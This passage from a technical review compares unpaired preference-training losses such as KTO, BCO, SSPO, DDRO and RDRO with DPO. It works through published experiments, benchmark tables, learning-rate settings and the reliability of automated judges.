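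This correction accounts for shared preferences but does not match the prompts of good and bad examples. If the target user reviews only films and the others review kitchen equipment, the loss still lowers the probability of all kitchen reviews, good or bad. The tests use prompts from the target user, so they would hardly reveal any damage. A developer who wanted one model to serve many people would have more reason to worry about this damage.

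### Labelling unrated outputs with a threshold

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, start from a small set of pairs and a large set of single outputs with no labels at all, such as ordinary SFT data. Their method, SSPO, creates the missing labels as it trains:

1. It gives each output a reward of β · log π(y|x)/|y|, where |y| is the output's length. There is no reference model.
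2. It estimates how the rewards of the good and bad outputs in the pairs are distributed, and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of them.
3. It labels an unrated output good if its reward is above the threshold and bad if it is below.
4. It trains on both sets, starting with the pairs alone and gradually giving the new labels more weight.

With Mistral-7B-Instruct, SSPO trained on 1% of UltraFeedback's pairs consistently beat strong baselines trained on 10%. This is good evidence that unlabelled text can replace many comparisons, but we can infer little from it about thumbs-up/thumbs-down data, where the labels already exist.

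A theorem shows that a single threshold can, with high probability, separate all the good rewards from all the bad ones if their averages are far enough apart. For 600 pairs, normally distributed rewards with equal spread and a 5% chance of failure, the two averages would have to be about nine standard deviations apart. Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a conceptual foundation, but the practical method looks for the threshold that makes the fewest errors.

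With a shared threshold, SSPO may also label outputs partly by their type of prompt. Its reward is an average log-probability per token, which depends on how predictable the text is as well as how good it is, so a routine piece of code can score higher than an excellent poem. A separate threshold for each prompt would avoid this, but SSPO would have to estimate something like DRO's V(x).

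## Do unpaired methods match paired ones in experiments?

When researchers split preference pairs into single examples, the best unpaired methods score about as well as DPO. KTO's results are the most mixed. It beat DPO in its developers' experiments but has usually trailed DPO on the newer Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models.

### KTO's early lead

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared KTO with DPO on seven models: four Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. The training data combined Anthropic's dialogues, OpenAssistant and SHP, a collection of Reddit answers ranked by votes. DPO used the outputs in pairs, and KTO used the same outputs individually. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those SFT would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

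After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO was better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

DPO's much longer answers explain the result without SFT. The DPO models tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation. Asked for shows like *Breaking Bad*, the 30-billion-parameter DPO model wrote the user's next several questions and answered those too, even after SFT. KTO kept answers at roughly their original length. A judge that favours concise answers will penalise rambling, so this comparison is of little use to a developer who plans to run SFT before DPO anyway. KTO could still let that developer skip SFT, because on the Llama models KTO alone did as well as SFT followed by DPO.

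KTO's biggest lead came from one epoch of training on UltraFeedback, starting from Zephyr-SFT. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the average covers six tests:

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO, all outputs | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 11.6 | 39.7 |

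DPO raised the average by only 0.2 points, so a better-tuned DPO run might have closed some of the gap with KTO.

The last row also rules out extra training steps as an explanation for KTO's performance. Splitting pairs doubles the number of examples, so at the same batch size KTO takes twice as many steps as DPO. With one output per prompt, it takes the same number of steps as DPO and trains on half as much text. KTO's average score barely fell, but a 6.5-point gain in multilingual question answering offset losses of about 3 points on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard.

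### Taking the pairs away

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated the test by training Mistral-7B with KTO on only one output per prompt from OpenAssistant, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all outputs, 60.0% for DPO and 62.1% for Mistral's official instruction-tuned model. The 90% confidence intervals extend 3 to 4 points in each direction, so these results show that KTO did about as well as DPO with much less data, but not that it did better.

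The Llama-7B experiment that discarded up to 90% of the good outputs was a harsher test. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs, but DPO was a weak baseline at this size. In the same series of experiments, preference training gave models of up to 7 billion parameters virtually no gain over SFT, and models trained with DPO without SFT rambled. The result shows that KTO can tolerate a ratio of one good output to ten bad ones, but not how much a stronger model would lose if 90% of the good outputs were discarded.

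### Human judges

Ethayarajh and colleagues hired annotators to compare each model's answers with the dataset's own answers on 256 prompts sampled from OpenAssistant. The annotators skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each model. They preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, which did not differ significantly.

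KTO's lead was 5.6 points larger with human judges than with GPT-4, but that difference has a standard error of roughly the same size, so the samples are too small to establish that people favour KTO more strongly than GPT-4 does.

More worryingly, GPT-4 made the same choice as the human worker in only 68.7% of the KTO comparisons and 65.9% of the DPO ones. If they had chosen independently, with the same overall win rates, they would have agreed 57% and 52% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore only modestly better than chance at predicting a particular worker's choice. Averaging over many prompts removes much of this noise, but not any systematic bias in the automated judge that people don't share. All the other comparisons between methods in this section rely on automated judges or benchmark questions.

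### BCO's developers put DPO ahead of KTO

Jung and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and two Qwen 2.5 models (3 and 7 billion). After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained the models on UltraFeedback and on Capybara, a set of multi-turn conversations. They used GPT-4o to judge the models' answers against the preferred answers in the test set, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

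KTO improved on SFT but did worse than DPO in most configurations. BCO performed about as well as DPO. It scored higher than DPO on the two larger models with UltraFeedback, but not significantly.

The other dataset, HelpSteer2, is closer to ordinary user feedback. Most of its prompts come from conversations that people shared online, and annotators scored two answers to each prompt for helpfulness. DPO trained on the better and worse answer in each pair. For KTO and BCO, answers with the top score of 4 were labeled thumbs-up and all others thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two smaller ones.

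These labels carry information that the pairs lack. If two answers score 3 and 1, DPO trains the model to prefer the first, whereas BCO treats both as bad. But most of the data still have the structure of split pairs. Jung and colleagues dropped every pair with equal scores, so no prompt can have two good outputs. Since 38.65% of the outputs are good, 77% of the prompts must have one good and one bad output, and the other 23% must have two bad ones.

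The KTO runs may also have used a bad setting. Jung and colleagues report that they set λ_U to 1.58 to correct for the shortage of good outputs. But λ_U multiplies the loss on bad outputs, which were already the majority. With λ_U at 1.58 and λ_D at 1, bad outputs would have had 2.5 times the total weight of good ones, far outside the range that KTO's developers recommend. The paper may name the wrong constant, but if the reported setting is accurate, this was a poor test of KTO.

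They also trained two instruction-tuned models on HelpSteer2. Arena-Hard measures win rates against an older GPT-4 on difficult user questions, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for answer length:

| Training | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
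| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| NCA | 25.6 | 29.6 | 30.2 | 49.0 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO beat DPO on Arena-Hard by 1.9 points with Llama and 2.8 with Qwen, but each score has a confidence interval of about ±2 points. None of these methods improved Qwen's AlpacaEval 2 score, and KTO lowered it by 3 points. In these experiments, the starting model affected scores more than the choice of loss did.

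### DDRO and RDRO

Higuchi and Suzuki tested DDRO on three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B. On unpaired UltraFeedback data, DDRO matched or exceeded KTO and BCO on reasoning, school mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. KTO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, with a Llama 3 model as the judge.

They then trained DPO on UltraFeedback pairs and DDRO on the same data with the pairs split up. DDRO did about as well as DPO or slightly better on all five benchmarks. They call this surprising, because splitting discards the link between the two outputs. However, splitting loses less information than usual here because of how the pairs were built. The good output is the highest-scoring of four answers to its prompt, and the bad one is chosen at random from the other three. A "good" label therefore means much more than "better than one other answer", and most of that meaning remains after splitting.

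These models were also weak by later standards and had not been instruction-tuned before the experiment. Two losses can look equal on a mathematics test because the model solves very few of the problems whichever loss it is trained with.

Takahashi and colleagues provide a more current comparison. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models on a mixture of three feedback datasets, giving DPO and SimPO (a paired method without a reference model) 6,750 pairs and the unpaired methods the 13,500 separate outputs. A second dataset, a filtered part of UltraFeedback, has only one output per prompt, with 6,088 good and 9,644 bad outputs, so the paired methods cannot use it. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three seeds:

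| Data and method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Pairs, SimPO | 6.6 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 15.9 |
| Split pairs, KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Split pairs, DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Split pairs, RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| One output per prompt, KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| One output per prompt, DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
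| One output per prompt, RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |

DPO beats KTO on three of the four models, but whether paired or unpaired methods do better overall depends on the model. On both Qwen models, each paired method beats every unpaired one, while the reverse is true on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. A developer who ran this experiment on a single model could have concluded that either kind of method is better.

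On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, KTO scores 13.9 with split pairs and 9.3 with one output per prompt, while RDRO's score hardly changes. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that training is easier when every prompt has both a good and a bad output. The two datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate that effect. The imbalance between labels may also have contributed to KTO's lower score. If KTO's λ constants stayed at 1, good outputs had only 63% of the total weight of bad ones, again below the recommended range.

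DDRO and RDRO both need a value for t, the share of good outputs. Takahashi and colleagues set it to the share in the dataset and then tried other values. A wrong value did little harm to RDRO, which is reassuring because a constant t is implausible. On the one-output data, RDRO outperformed DDRO at every value tested.

### DRO and diffusion models

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on two T5 models, using PaLM 2 as the judge and five sets of 1,000 test prompts. DRO won 63.4% of direct comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion.

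DRO beat the SFT model in 78.9% of comparisons at the smaller model size and 81.5% at the larger. KTO beat it in 67.5% and 78.2%, respectively. DRO's lead over KTO shrank from 11.4 points to 3.3, but two sizes are too few to tell whether it would disappear in a larger model.

DRO learned from numerical scores and KTO only from binary labels, so the experiment is weak evidence about which method would do better with thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. The main results also include no paired method.

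Richemond and colleagues did tune KTO's β, trying three values and using the best one. The best was 5, the largest they tried and 50 times KTO's usual default. At β = 5, the gradient weight falls to half its peak only 0.35 nats from the baseline, so an example contributes very little once the model has moved slightly. This early saturation may have helped by limiting the damage from a learning rate that was too high for KTO. They varied DRO's learning rate over a 50-fold range and found little effect, but report no similar test for KTO.

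Jindal and colleagues used their version of KTO to train LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. An automated judge gave the trained model adjusted win rates against the original of 65.9% after training on the same kind of three-dataset mixture that Takahashi and colleagues used, and 62.3% after training on UltraFeedback. These results show that unpaired training can improve a diffusion language model, but they don't compare it with a paired method.

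### Why do the results for KTO conflict?

Low learning rates may explain both sets of results. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, but Jung and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for most of their runs and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the HelpSteer2 win rates, and Takahashi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout. These lower rates are typical for DPO. The KTO models may have barely moved from their starting point, and Jung and colleagues did find that KTO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO.

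This cannot be the whole explanation, because KTO still did better when Ethayarajh and colleagues ran it at DPO's default learning rate in their main comparisons.

A low learning rate also does more harm in a short training run than in a long one, and the runs by Takahashi and colleagues were short. With 13,500 outputs and a batch size of 128, KTO took only about 105 steps. DPO took about 53 if its batches contained 128 pairs. In that case, KTO had twice as many steps to compensate, but it still did worse than DPO on three models.

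The starting models may also explain the difference. Unlike the models of Jung and colleagues, Zephyr-SFT had not already been trained on the preferred answers, so it may have had more to learn from the good outputs during KTO. But KTO usually trailed DPO on the instruction-tuned models too, which is evidence against this explanation because those models had no extra SFT on the preferred answers.

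Answer length may have influenced the judges. In the UltraFeedback and Capybara experiments, Jung and colleagues did not adjust win rates for length, though they told the judge to ignore it. The average number of tokens in an answer was:

| Model and data | DPO | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | 326 | 298 | 333 |
| Llama 3B, Capybara | 387 | 323 | 417 |
| Qwen 3B, UltraFeedback | 325 | 317 | 337 |
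| Qwen 3B, Capybara | 375 | 345 | 398 |

KTO's answers were shorter than DPO's in every case, and BCO's were longer. Jung and colleagues note that performance roughly rose with length. Longer answers can be better, so this doesn't prove the judge was biased, but a bias toward length would produce the same ranking of the three methods. After adjustment for length, KTO still trailed DPO by 2.6 points on the instruction-tuned Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, so length explains at most part of its deficit.

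Each of these papers introduces a method that ranks first or close to first in its experiments. Developers know their own method best and have a reason to keep adjusting it until it works. Jung and colleagues and Takahashi and colleagues are more neutral when they compare KTO with DPO, because they promote neither. But KTO is the closer rival to their own methods, so a weak KTO result helps their case more than a weak DPO result.

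In the fixed-data runs for *Humanline*, KTO scored 17.4% and DPO 18.1%. This is the most useful check because two of the three people who wrote the paper had helped develop KTO, so rivalry can't explain why it didn't lead. KTO's large advantage with Zephyr seems to depend on that model and those settings.

### The missing test on real feedback

Experiments usually test paired and unpaired methods on the same outputs. This is a fair way to compare loss functions, but it leaves out the main attraction of unpaired feedback, which is that a developer can collect far more of it. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO on the assumption that the extra data would make up for a weaker signal. A direct test would train one model on paid comparisons and another on user ratings, with equal budgets for buying the comparisons and for collecting and cleaning the ratings. None of the experiments described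 above does this.

The experiments also don't use a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down from a deployed chatbot. Jung and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary labels, and Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests in deployed systems. HelpSteer2 has realistic prompts, but annotators rated both answers to every prompt. Keeping one output per prompt at random doesn't reproduce how users choose which answers to rate. It also doesn't reproduce the mismatch between the prompts that have good outputs and those that have bad ones. In one of Jung and colleagues' tests, that mismatch made KTO perform worse than SFT.

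Meta and OpenAI have both described training on user reactions, but they turned the reactions into reward signals instead of using an unpaired loss. According to Ethayarajh, GLM-5 used Humanline, but Humanline also works with DPO and GRPO, so GLM-5 was not necessarily trained with KTO.

### When should a developer choose KTO?

Ethayarajh and colleagues call KTO the natural choice when feedback is binary, especially if one label is much more common than the other. For paired data, they recommend DPO if the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO otherwise.

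The first part of this advice is sound, since DPO cannot use single outputs. The experiment with one good output for every ten bad ones also supports the claim that KTO tolerates imbalance, provided that the developer adjusts λ. But for binary data, the choice is now between KTO and other unpaired methods. BCO did better than KTO in Jung and colleagues' experiments, and DDRO and RDRO did significantly better on the two Llama models with one output per prompt. In each case a rival team ran KTO at a low learning rate, so these results are a good reason to try the alternatives but not to rule out KTO.

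The evidence for the second part is weaker. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that noise and contradictions in UltraFeedback help explain why KTO beat DPO on it. But on versions of the same dataset, Jung and colleagues found that DPO did better in most cases, and Liu and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost equally well. The labels were about equally noisy in each study, so noise alone cannot explain which method did better.

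A direct test of whether KTO handles noisy labels better than DPO would flip a known share of the labels and train each method at its own best learning rate. Nishimori and colleagues came close by flipping labels in paired data, where a sigmoid loss like KTO's performed better than DPO's log-loss. That result supports the theory behind using KTO on noisy data, but it doesn't show how noisy a dataset must be before KTO becomes the better choice. Ethayarajh and colleagues also conclude that no single loss is best in every setting, and the later experiments support that conclusion better than a rule based on noise. Developers with paired data can split the pairs into single examples for KTO and run both methods on their own model, tuning the learning rate separately for each.
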